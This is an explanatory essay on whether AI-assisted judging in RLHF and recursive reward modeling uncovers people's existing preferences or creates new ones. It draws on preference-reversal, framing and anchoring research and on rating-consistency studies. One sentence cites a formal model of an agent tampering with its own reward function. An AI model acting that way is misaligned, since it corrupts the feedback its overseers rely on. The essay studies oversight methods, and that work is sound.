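# Whether AI-assisted evaluation reveals existing preferences or constructs new ones

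## What is AI-assisted evaluation meant to measure?

In AI-assisted evaluation, a person judges the output of an AI system with help from a second AI. The second AI, the assistant, may summarize a long output, criticize it, check its facts or suggest a verdict. The person, the judge, may be a user or a paid rater. Developers collect the judges' verdicts to train AI systems, and they treat each verdict as evidence of what people want those systems to do.

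That use assumes that the judge already has a preference between the outputs, or holds values from which one follows, which the assistant can help bring out. But psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for one. If a judge does so while reading an assistant's summary, the summary may help create the preference, and it is then much less clear what the verdict is evidence of.

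### Learning from human feedback

The dominant method for training language models to do what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers written by people. Next, they show judges two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would rate higher. Last, they train the first model to produce answers that score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version, since otherwise it may exploit flaws in the reward model. RLHF uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

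To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(judge chooses A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the value of answer A, which nobody observes, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in value into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal value, the judge has a 50% chance of picking either one. If their values differ by 1, the judge has about a 73% chance of picking the better answer, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

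*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions the formula makes about the judge: preferences never run in a circle, a single number for each answer captures them, only the difference between two numbers affects the choice, and each comparison is independent of the others. All four often fail in practice. Combined preferences can run in a circle even when every judge is consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three judges prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two to one. Researchers can address this by modeling the pattern of choices directly instead of using a single score.

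A more basic assumption, usually unexamined, is that the judge had a preference before the comparison and that the choice is a noisy report of it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested part of this assumption on choices made by language models and found inconsistencies too large to be noise around one ranking. Such a test can identify a judge whose choices are incoherent, but not one who formed a coherent ranking only moments before choosing.

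In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about raters in general. They argue that RLHF assumes each judge has a preference and that the task captures it, while critics have mostly attacked a third assumption, that aggregating judges who disagree recovers the truth. They accept that the first two assumptions hold reasonably well where one answer is plainly better. In other cases, the formula can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. If a judge picks A over B three times in four, the formula gives A a lead of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that this may well reflect a real, weak preference on which developers can defensibly train. But A would get the same lead from a judge with no opinion who always clicks the first answer and happens to see A first three times in four.

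### Recursive reward modeling

Judges can only compare outputs that they can understand. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a way past that limit in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They wanted to build agents (AI systems that act in an environment) that behave as the user intends. The user understands the objective only implicitly and cannot write it down as a score, so a reward model has to learn it from feedback. Leike and colleagues considered a single agent with a single user and set aside the question of whose preferences should count.

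The proposal depends on two assumptions: that a system can learn user intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy", and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behavior. Leike and colleagues concede that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, but think it holds again once the user also wants an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

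Some outcomes are still too hard for a user to evaluate without help. Machine code is too technical for most people, and the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem take too long to appear. For such tasks, the user applies reward modeling recursively. In step 1, the user trains agent A₁ with unaided feedback. In each later step k, the user trains agent Aₖ while the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps evaluate what Aₖ does. The helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent being evaluated. The helper may supply relevant background, summarize large amounts of data, interpret the internals of Aₖ, or solve sub-problems that the user has separated out.

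Their main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so an assistant summarizes the plot and character development, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. These tasks depend on the user's preferences to different degrees. Spelling mostly has a right answer. A plot summary can be accurate and still leave out a subplot that the user would have loved. Whether prose flows is partly a matter of taste, and the reward model has to learn the user's taste.

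Leike and colleagues expect that as k grows, the user will do a smaller share of the evaluation and leave more of the details to automated systems. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

### Where judges get AI help now

It is hard to know how much current training data comes from assisted judges. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and notes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols, such as recursive reward modeling, in production.

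Simpler kinds of help are in use, mostly for code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained at OpenAI to point out problems in model-written code so that people could evaluate it more accurately. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that by late 2025 a review model was checking every internal pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) at OpenAI, and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive.

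In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied paid raters who judged whether sentences from Gemini models were accurate. Some raters saw only search results and quoted evidence, while others also saw an AI assistant's reasoning, verdict or confidence. Because each sentence had a reference label, the researchers could check whether the assistance made raters more accurate. Preferences have no such labels. Jain and colleagues argue that human input will remain necessary partly because people are, by definition, more accurate than any AI about human preferences. That argument is weaker if an AI helped form the preference.

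A small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) resembles another example in Leike and colleagues' proposal, in which an agent writes research papers. Four people used the same AI critique to help them rate a paper, and they gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original human reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four people and one paper, the narrower spread may be due to chance. The critique may also have given all four people the same reasons, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether they would have recognized those reasons as their own.

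### The assumption in formal terms

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew reward modeling as a diagram of causes and effects. Without the time steps, their equation for feedback is:

D = G(outcomes; Θ)

D is the feedback, for example a set of labels. The outcomes are whatever the AI did. Θ (theta) is the judge's preferences, which nobody observes. G is the process that turns outcomes and preferences into feedback, including everything from the wording of the question to the time the judge has. In recursive reward modeling, Everitt and colleagues count the earlier agents as part of G. The assistant is therefore part of the measuring instrument, and developers fit the reward model to D without observing Θ.

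On the "reveals" reading, Θ is fixed before G operates. A good assistant makes D a more faithful report of Θ and a bad one makes it less faithful, but neither changes Θ. Everitt and colleagues write the model this way. Their Θ has no time index, and nothing in their equations changes it.

On the "constructs" reading, G helps to produce Θ. The judge starts without a ranking, the assistant's critique or summary brings some considerations to mind, and the judge builds a ranking from them. In a bleaker version, there is no Θ at all, and the judge answers because the task requires an answer.

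The notation could allow Θ to change over time. Elsewhere in the same paper, when Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that can tamper with its own reward function, they give the reward parameter a separate value at every time step. They do not do this for the judge's preferences, but if they did, the preference after each evaluation would depend on the preference before it and on the help the judge received.

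They explain that Θ cannot be dropped from the diagram because nothing else would account for the correlation between one piece of feedback and another. This is a fair reason to believe in Θ when the judge works alone, but a weaker one when an assistant takes part, because an assistant that praises brisk plots every time will also make the judge's labels correlated.

### Intent, preference, factual judgment and label

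AI assistance can change a judge's label without changing the judge's preferences. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The judge preferred the second answer. That label may reflect a factual judgment that Ramaphosa held the office, a preference for cautious answers, or both.

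Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to pull these apart. They model a judge's evaluation as a sum over features of the AI's behavior:

evaluation = Σ (how far the judge believes the feature is present) × (how much the judge values it)

The motivating case is an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the judges believed it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. An assistant that pointed out the gap would have changed their belief, and therefore their feedback, but not their preference for grasping over not grasping. This kind of case most strongly supports the view that AI assistance reveals existing preferences. An assistant that convinced the judges that graceful movement matters more than grasping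 would have changed their values instead. Much assistance affects both beliefs and values. For example, calling a novel's ending abrupt describes the text and also marks abruptness as a fault.

Lang and Forré treat the judge's values as fixed but acknowledge that people may not have full access to them. On this view, an assistant could help judges work out what they already care about.

User intent also differs, in that it is what the user wants the system to bring about. It can leave much undecided, since a person may sincerely want a fantasy novel and have no preference between two endings. The gap between intent and preference is wider with paid raters. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that raters may be employed to extend the designers' own judgments, to provide evidence about facts or community views, or to exercise some authority of their own. OpenAI stated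 that it was aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, to its own researchers' preferences. A rater instructed to apply those preferences can give a good label that has nothing to do with what the rater likes, and the relevant Θ is then the designers'.

Finally, the label is the mark recorded in the dataset, and it can reflect things other than preference or factual judgment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions may start to label differently. They present this as a possibility to audit for and have not shown that it happens.

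The question is therefore whether an assisted judge's label reflects a preference that the judge already held or that follows from the judge's existing values, or one that the assistance helped to create. The difference matters for training because developers fit the reward model to both kinds of label in the same way. OpenAI's reward models learn from millions of human judgments, and Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that such models can absorb labeling artifacts and unintended biases. If assistants supply the criteria by which judges choose, developers will train the next model to satisfy the assistants' criteria while believing those criteria are the users' own. In a recursive scheme, that model then helps with the next round of judging. Leike and colleagues argue that the chain of agents can stay aligned if errors remain bounded from one step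 to the next. But an error here is a departure from what the user wanted, so if each round also changes what the user wants, there is no fixed standard for measuring the error.

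## Do people hold preferences before they are asked?

Psychologists and economists have argued since the 1970s over whether people have preferences before someone asks about them. In 1990, the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler described the main positions with an old story about three baseball umpires. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who did much of the early research, quotes the story in his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*.

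Three umpires' descriptions of how they call pitches illustrate three views of preferences. The first says he calls pitches as they are. On this view, people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table, and report them accurately. The second says he calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, preferences exist, as body temperature does, but people read them with some error and perhaps bias. The third says that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". On this view, people make their preferences while they answer.

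Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence best fitted the view that people construct their preferences when asked. RLHF usually relies on the assumption that people already hold preferences and report them with some error.

Researchers who measured values long made a similar assumption. In *Knowing What You Want*, a 1980 chapter, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein called it an "article of faith" in their field that people have reasonably well-defined opinions that careful questioning can bring out. If so, a questionnaire would be a neutral tool. The three doubted the assumption for complex and unfamiliar issues, where people may not know what they want and small changes in a question can greatly change the answer.

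In 1991, Fischhoff set out a middle view in which people hold a few basic values and work out more specific preferences from them when a question requires it. A person who has never thought about the price of a cleaner river may still care about wildlife and household bills, and can build an answer from those.

Whether someone's answer expresses a preference she already held depends on how far her basic values determine it. Suppose a reader who likes quick plots and rich characters compares two drafts of a novel for the first time. If one draft has both the quicker plot and the richer characters, her values determine her answer, so she already held a preference for that draft. But if one draft is quicker and the other has richer characters, she needs to know how much pace she would give up for character. She may know this from years of reading. If she doesn't, she has to decide while comparing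 the drafts, and her preference is constructed.

To test whether preferences exist in advance, researchers ask about the same preference in different ways. We can find the heavier of two stones by comparing them on a pan balance or by weighing each one on a scale. Both methods give the same order because the stones have weights before anyone measures them. If people already hold preferences, different ways of asking should also produce the same ranking. Slovic divides this requirement into procedure invariance, which means that the ranking should not depend on the method of asking, and description invariance, which means that it should not depend on the wording of the options.

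### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested procedure invariance with pairs of bets. In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. One pair was:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

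Both bets return about $3.95 per play on average. After about an hour of other work, the students saw each bet alone, imagined owning a ticket to play it, and named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A student who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it.

Most of the time, students who chose the safe bet did the opposite. Over six pairs of bets, the answers fell out as follows:

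| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. They had also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose. These ratings were about as high when their prices later contradicted their choice as when the two matched, so the students weren't simply indifferent between the bets.

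Carelessness can't explain the table either. Suppose that each student truly prefers one of the two bets, and that p is the probability that it is the safe bet. Students report the wrong bet with probability r when they choose and with probability s when they set prices. If we label the cells of the table a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the probability of the common reversal is

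b = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

The first term covers students who prefer the safe bet, choose it, and get the prices wrong. The second covers students who prefer the long shot, choose wrongly, and get the prices right. Writing out the other three cells in the same way and solving for p gives

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, so no value of p fits the data. Lichtenstein and Slovic's other two experiments gave the same result. A single preference with random errors around it, which is roughly what reward modeling assumes, could not have produced these answers.

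Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that students used different methods for the two tasks. When they set a price, they started with the amount they could win and adjusted it downward for the odds and the possible loss. They usually adjusted too little, so the long shot's $16 prize led them to price it too high. This is an early example of anchoring. When they chose between two bets, they had no starting point to adjust from and could compare the odds and losses directly.

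Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets and asked for buying prices instead of selling prices, supports this. Reversals were less common, partly because people ask more for a bet when they sell it than they would pay to buy it. But students' choices and prices depended on different features of the bets. Students more often chose the safe bet when the long shot carried the larger possible loss (a correlation of 0.82 across the pairs), while the difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more often students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but prize size had almost no relation to their choices.

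In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money. The experimenter explained at length why stating honest prices was in their interest, asked each question three times, and reminded the students of their earlier answers before they gave a final one. They still chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for the opposite reversal.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to talk 11 of these students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter showed them how their answers could cost them money, and two refused to change anything.

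Lichtenstein and Slovic also released a transcript of one such interview. The student had chosen the safe bet every time, but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein explained that she could sell him the long shot for 550 points, trade it for the safe bet, which he liked better, and then buy the safe bet back for 401. He would have lost 149 points, and she would own both bets again and could repeat the process. He saw the problem at once and admitted that his reasoning "ain't so good". But when she suggested lowering his price for the long shot to 399, he said he wasn't willing to sell it for that, and also that he would not be happier playing it.

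This student had two conflicting answers, and both seemed right to him. If he held one ranking all along, he could not identify it even after reflecting and having the cost explained to him. The six students who gave way quickly are harder to interpret, because they may have noticed a mistake or may have wanted to please the experimenter.

### Is one of the answers a mistake?

Many economists expected reversals to disappear in a better experiment. According to Slovic, David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed 13 criticisms and possible flaws, including that people might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid people according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the study, but the reversals remained. Other economists raised the stakes or put the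 cash on a desk in front of the participant and still found reversals, although somewhat fewer in the study with the cash.

Experience with gambling didn't remove preference reversals either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino. In one pair of bets, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The patrons chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet set a higher selling price on the long shot. The patrons knew how to place bets but probably had much less practice selling them.

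The patrons may still have preferred the safe bet all along, and pricing may be a biased way to measure that preference. To examine this, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, added a sum of cash to the comparison. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then has this person choose between each bet and $5. If the person takes $5 over the long shot, the $6 price was too high, judged by the person's own choices. If the person takes the safe bet over $5, the $4 price was too low. If the person takes the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safe bet, the choices are circular, because this person also chose the safe bet over the long shot.

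Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals involved such a circle. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and in nearly two-thirds of all the reversals people had overpriced the long shot. Tversky and colleagues attribute this overpricing to people giving prizes more weight when they set a price, because prizes and prices are both amounts of money. In related work, when Slovic and two colleagues replaced the money prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week of free films, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

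These results support the biased-reading view, because people's choices were mostly consistent with one another and most of the mismatch between choices and prices came from the prices. But Slovic warns that "overpricing" only describes the direction of that mismatch. It doesn't establish that choices show what people really want, and choices have distortions of their own.

In his road safety example, researchers asked people to choose between two programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life saved. 67% chose the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. The researchers used each person's answer to infer which program they would choose with the original numbers. Only 4% of these inferred choices favored the program that saved more lives.

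A likely explanation is that when people choose, they look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is a good one. When they fill in a number, they have to weigh lives against money. Either method could be the biased one. Judges in RLHF usually report their preferences by choosing, and we can't assume that choosing is neutral just because it is easier.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, kept the method of asking the same but changed how the options were described. They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students could choose Program A, which would save 200 people, or Program B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most students (72%) chose Program A.

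Another 155 students read the same story, but with the programs' results stated as deaths. With Program C, 400 people would die. With Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Programs C and D have the same outcomes as A and B, respectively, but only 22% of these students chose C.

This is a framing effect, and it violates description invariance. Each student saw only one version, so Tversky and Kahneman did not observe anyone changing their choice. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the sure program in one version and the gamble in the other, since 72% chose the sure program in one group and 22% in the other. Up to half could have given the same answer to both. Tversky and Kahneman describe such effects as large and systematic, but "by no means universal".

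They explain the shift with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Suppose the value of saving lives grows with the square root of the number saved, ignoring the adjustments that prospect theory makes for probabilities. Saving 200 people for sure is then worth about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so people prefer the sure option. If the same outcomes are described as deaths, losing 400 people for sure is worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth about −16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The curve is the same in both cases, but the wording changes the reference point.

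If prospect theory is right, the students already had a stable attitude toward gains and losses before they were asked, which fits Fischhoff's middle view well. But that attitude did not determine a ranking of the two programs until the wording supplied a reference point.

A different problem from the same paper shows what it looks like when people do hold a preference and fail to apply it. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two decisions together:

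1. Take a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000.
2. Take a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

In the two decisions, 73% of students took the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second, while 3% did the reverse. But the choice most students made amounts to a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The reverse amounts to a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which means a larger gain or a smaller loss at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 people the combined versions, all 86 chose the better one.

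Everyone in this experiment presumably already preferred more money to less. Adding up the amounts let them see which option gave them what they wanted. In the disease problem, by contrast, someone who sees both versions side by side learns that they describe the same programs, but still has to decide whether to gamble with 600 lives.

Tversky and Kahneman compare inconsistent preferences to mountains whose relative heights seem to change as a traveler moves. The traveler concludes that some of the impressions must be wrong, because each mountain has a true height. People also want their answers about preferences to agree, but they have no objective standard, like a mountain's height, for deciding which answer is wrong.

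### Prices from random numbers

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published an experiment in which a plainly arbitrary number influenced how much people said they would pay. They showed business students wine, chocolates, computer accessories and other goods. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would pay that much for each item. The students then stated the most they would pay, under rules that could lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were above the median stated prices 57% to 107% higher than those whose digits were below it.

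A question about a random price gives the students no information about the wine, so asking it first should not change how much they value the wine. If it does, procedure invariance fails. Nearly all of the students still put a higher price on the better of two wines, and on a keyboard than on a trackball. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". The students seemed to know which goods were worth more but not how much any of them was worth, so a random number could influence the prices they gave.

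Later experiments found weaker effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used the same method and found very little anchoring with common consumer goods and none with lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another experiment from the 2003 paper, in which people say how much money they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect. A 2021 meta-analysis of such studies by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect. So random numbers can influence what people say they would pay, but the near doubling of prices in the original experiment is not a good guide to the size of the effect.

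When people judge AI outputs, this kind of anchoring is a greater problem for scores than for comparisons. A judge who scores an answer out of 10 has to choose a level on a scale, as the students did when they chose a price. Picking the better of two answers requires only an order, and the students' order stayed largely consistent. Comparisons are less protected from anchoring when the suggestion is about the order itself, such as when an AI assistant says which of two answers is better.

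### Practice and discovery

According to Slovic, two teams of economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in the early 1990s, using markets in which people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback, and were harshly penalized for being inconsistent.

Plott, who had failed to remove reversals in 1979, argued from such results in 1996 that people discover their preferences. When they first face an unfamiliar decision, they respond impulsively or with little thought. As they practice and see the consequences of their choices, their answers settle into a stable pattern that reflects what they wanted. On this account, the early experiments tested people before they had finished learning about themselves.

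This reply explains why inconsistency can be common in a laboratory and rarer among experienced buyers. But the disappearance of reversals does not by itself show that people have found a preference they already held. The student who could not decide between his two answers could have stopped losing points by lowering his price for the long shot, raising his price for the safe bet, or choosing the long shot. Losing points for inconsistency gives him a reason to make one of these changes, but no reason to make the one that matches a prior preference. If people discover their preferences, different kinds of practice should lead the same person to the same ranking, whereas if they construct them, the ranking may depend on the practice they happened to get.

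Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of product and develop stable ones as they gain experience. They compare a man buying his first baby stroller with a mother who has already owned one. The man notices that some strollers are heavier than others, but he doesn't know whether weight is good (because a heavy stroller is steady) or bad (because it is hard to push). The mother is certain that she wants a light one, and she looks at nothing else.

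To watch preferences develop, the researchers chose unpleasant noises, which nobody had experience with. The first study introduced 84 students to sounds that varied in loudness, length, and the number of points they earned for listening, which later counted toward their pay. One group only read descriptions of the sounds, and another read the descriptions and heard the sounds. Two more groups chose between pairs of sounds and then heard the one they had picked. One of these groups had easy choices, because the two sounds differed only in points. The other faced real trade-offs, such as between a softer sound and one that earned more points. Afterward, everyone compared 45 pairs made from ten new sounds.

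Preferences stabilized fastest in people who had faced the trade-offs. Two further studies found that making a choice, and making choices repeatedly, also made preferences more stable. This suggests that people learn how much they care about one feature compared with another largely by having to give something up. Reading about the options gives them much less practice at this.

We can't tell from the results whether the students found out how much they had always minded loud sounds or made up their minds during the session. This may not matter much for the next evaluation, because people can already hold a preference that they constructed earlier. The mother may have constructed her taste for light strollers while pushing a heavy one up a hill, but she already has it by the time she buys the second stroller. The difficulty for AI-assisted evaluation comes when the judge constructs a preference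 during the evaluation that is supposed to measure it.

### Inherent preferences

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher who had found many context effects, argued in 2008 that his field had gone too far in treating preferences as constructed. He accepted that people often construct their choices from whatever the situation offers, but he thought they also have inherent preferences, which are lasting dispositions to like some things and dislike others. Such a disposition may stay inactive until the person encounters the right object. For example, someone could be disposed to love a gadget they had never imagined, and find this out when they first use it.

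Simonson argues that many of the experiments test preferences about prices and labels, and that uncertainty about these doesn't show that people have no preferences about the experience of using a product. Someone may have no idea whether they would pay $20 or $40 for a pillow, or whether they want one labeled "medium", and still know after one night which pillow they like.

The idea is hard to disprove because, whatever a person ends up liking, someone can say the disposition was there before. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to predict the liking from something they measured in advance, or show that it stays the same when the context changes. Still, dispositions of this kind are plausible for food, music and stories, and they matter for the earlier example of a summary that leaves out a subplot the user would have loved. The user has no preference about that subplot yet,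 but a version of the novel without it would be worse for this user, for reasons the summary did not create.

### When people are likely to construct a preference

Most of the researchers described here could agree that people hold some preferences and construct others. Slovic limits his claim about constructed preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes and surgical treatments. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that people would waste effort if they ignored their experience and started again with every decision.

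People who know a kind of option well have often worked out what they want from it. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found little anchoring with common goods, while larger effects tend to appear with things people have never had to price, such as clean air. When researchers asked people about improved air quality and a better computer, 41% chose the air but put a higher cash value on the computer. However, familiarity with bets did not protect the casino patrons when they had to do something unfamiliar with them.

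When one option is better in every way that matters to a person, almost any method of asking will show that the person prefers it, as it did for the 86 people who saw the combined gambles. But if each option is better in some respect, the person has to decide how much each respect counts, and the wording or the method of asking can easily influence that decision.

Participants in the disease problem got no feedback on their answers, whereas a person who buys the wrong stroller finds out within a week. Without consequences, people can't learn that an answer was wrong for them, and nothing prompts them to reconcile two conflicting answers.

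These features often occur together in the tasks for which Leike and colleagues propose AI assistance. A user judging a new gene's effect on an ecosystem faces something unfamiliar, has to weigh different kinds of benefit and harm, and would wait years for feedback. Long novels are more familiar, but each draft will usually be better in some ways and worse in others, and a user who reads only a summary gets little of the experience that would bring out an inherent liking. Paid raters get even less feedback, because they compare answers to someone else's question and don't have to rely on either one.

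In other assisted tasks, the judge already has the relevant preference but lacks information, which is closer to the situation of the students who had not added up their gambles. A programmer who reads a model's bug report can often run the code to see whether it crashes. Someone who checks whether a sentence is accurate is looking for a fact, and almost everyone would rather have the true sentence. Many real tasks involve both existing preferences and unsettled ones. A code reviewer wants code that works, but may have no settled view on whether to accept less readable code for a faster program. An assistant that finds a crash helps this reviewer apply an existing preference. If it also recommends speed over readability, it is advising on the question where the reviewer is most likely to be still forming a preference.

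## Do unassisted ratings of AI outputs report held preferences?

One way to test whether an AI assistant changes people's preferences is to compare the ratings they give with and without its help. A difference would show that the assistant replaced real preferences with artificial ones only if the unassisted ratings reflected real preferences. If judges also construct preferences when they work alone, the difference shows only that they construct different ones with help.

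Most of the evidence so far concerns bets, prices and imagined diseases. People may find concrete answers from a chatbot easier to judge and may have firmer views about them. A few recent studies have tested ratings of AI outputs directly.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often had little to do with each other. On several issues, many people seemed to answer at random. They probably had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the spread of answers can change a lot when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

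Ghafouri and colleagues argue that judges in RLHF sometimes do the same, and they divide ratings into four types:

- A non-attitude comes from a judge who has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference says something about what the judge cares about, but may not carry over to another context.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the task, such as a judge who misunderstands the scale.
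- A genuine preference reflects the judge's values or tastes, although these may be only partly formed.

They want developers to discard non-attitudes, fix the tasks that produce artifacts, interpret constructed preferences with caution, and train on genuine ones.

Nobody can see which type a rating belongs to, so Ghafouri's team looks for consistency, as researchers did when studying preference reversals and framing. They check whether a judge rates an item the same way when the wording, order or day changes. This takes more than one rating, but most RLHF datasets contain only one rating per judge for each item.

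Consistency checks also miss differences in how judges interpret the rating criterion. A judge who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can each be perfectly consistent, and both express real preferences, but about different qualities.

### The same item with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues ran their checks on two datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM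 (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

These percentages are not error rates. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers, and someone who scores two different answers differently may like one more. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs contained prompts that the researchers expected people to rate differently. An appendix reports a rate of about 55% for a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs. But PRISM participants saw up to four different answers to each opening prompt, so a pool that large probably includes many answers that deserved different scores.

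A stricter test used only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but partly formed preference. They considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores for the greeting, so they called it a non-attitude. The answer about West could seem either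 balanced or evasive, so they called those ratings constructed. In one of the artifacts, the model had only repeated the prompt, and the participant scored that response 47 and 1.

These labels depend more on the content than on anything the researchers knew about the judges. One participant's rating moved 33 points on Kanye West; the same shift on a greeting would probably have been labeled a non-attitude. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may produce the same scores. They are somewhat reassured that all 18 cases with generic content were labeled non-attitudes, while none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or task-based content were. But they used content to assign the labels, so this pattern is weak evidence that the categories are right.

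We can't use the 44 cases to estimate how common non-attitudes are either, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The cases exclude, for example, anyone who scored the same greeting 80 both times.

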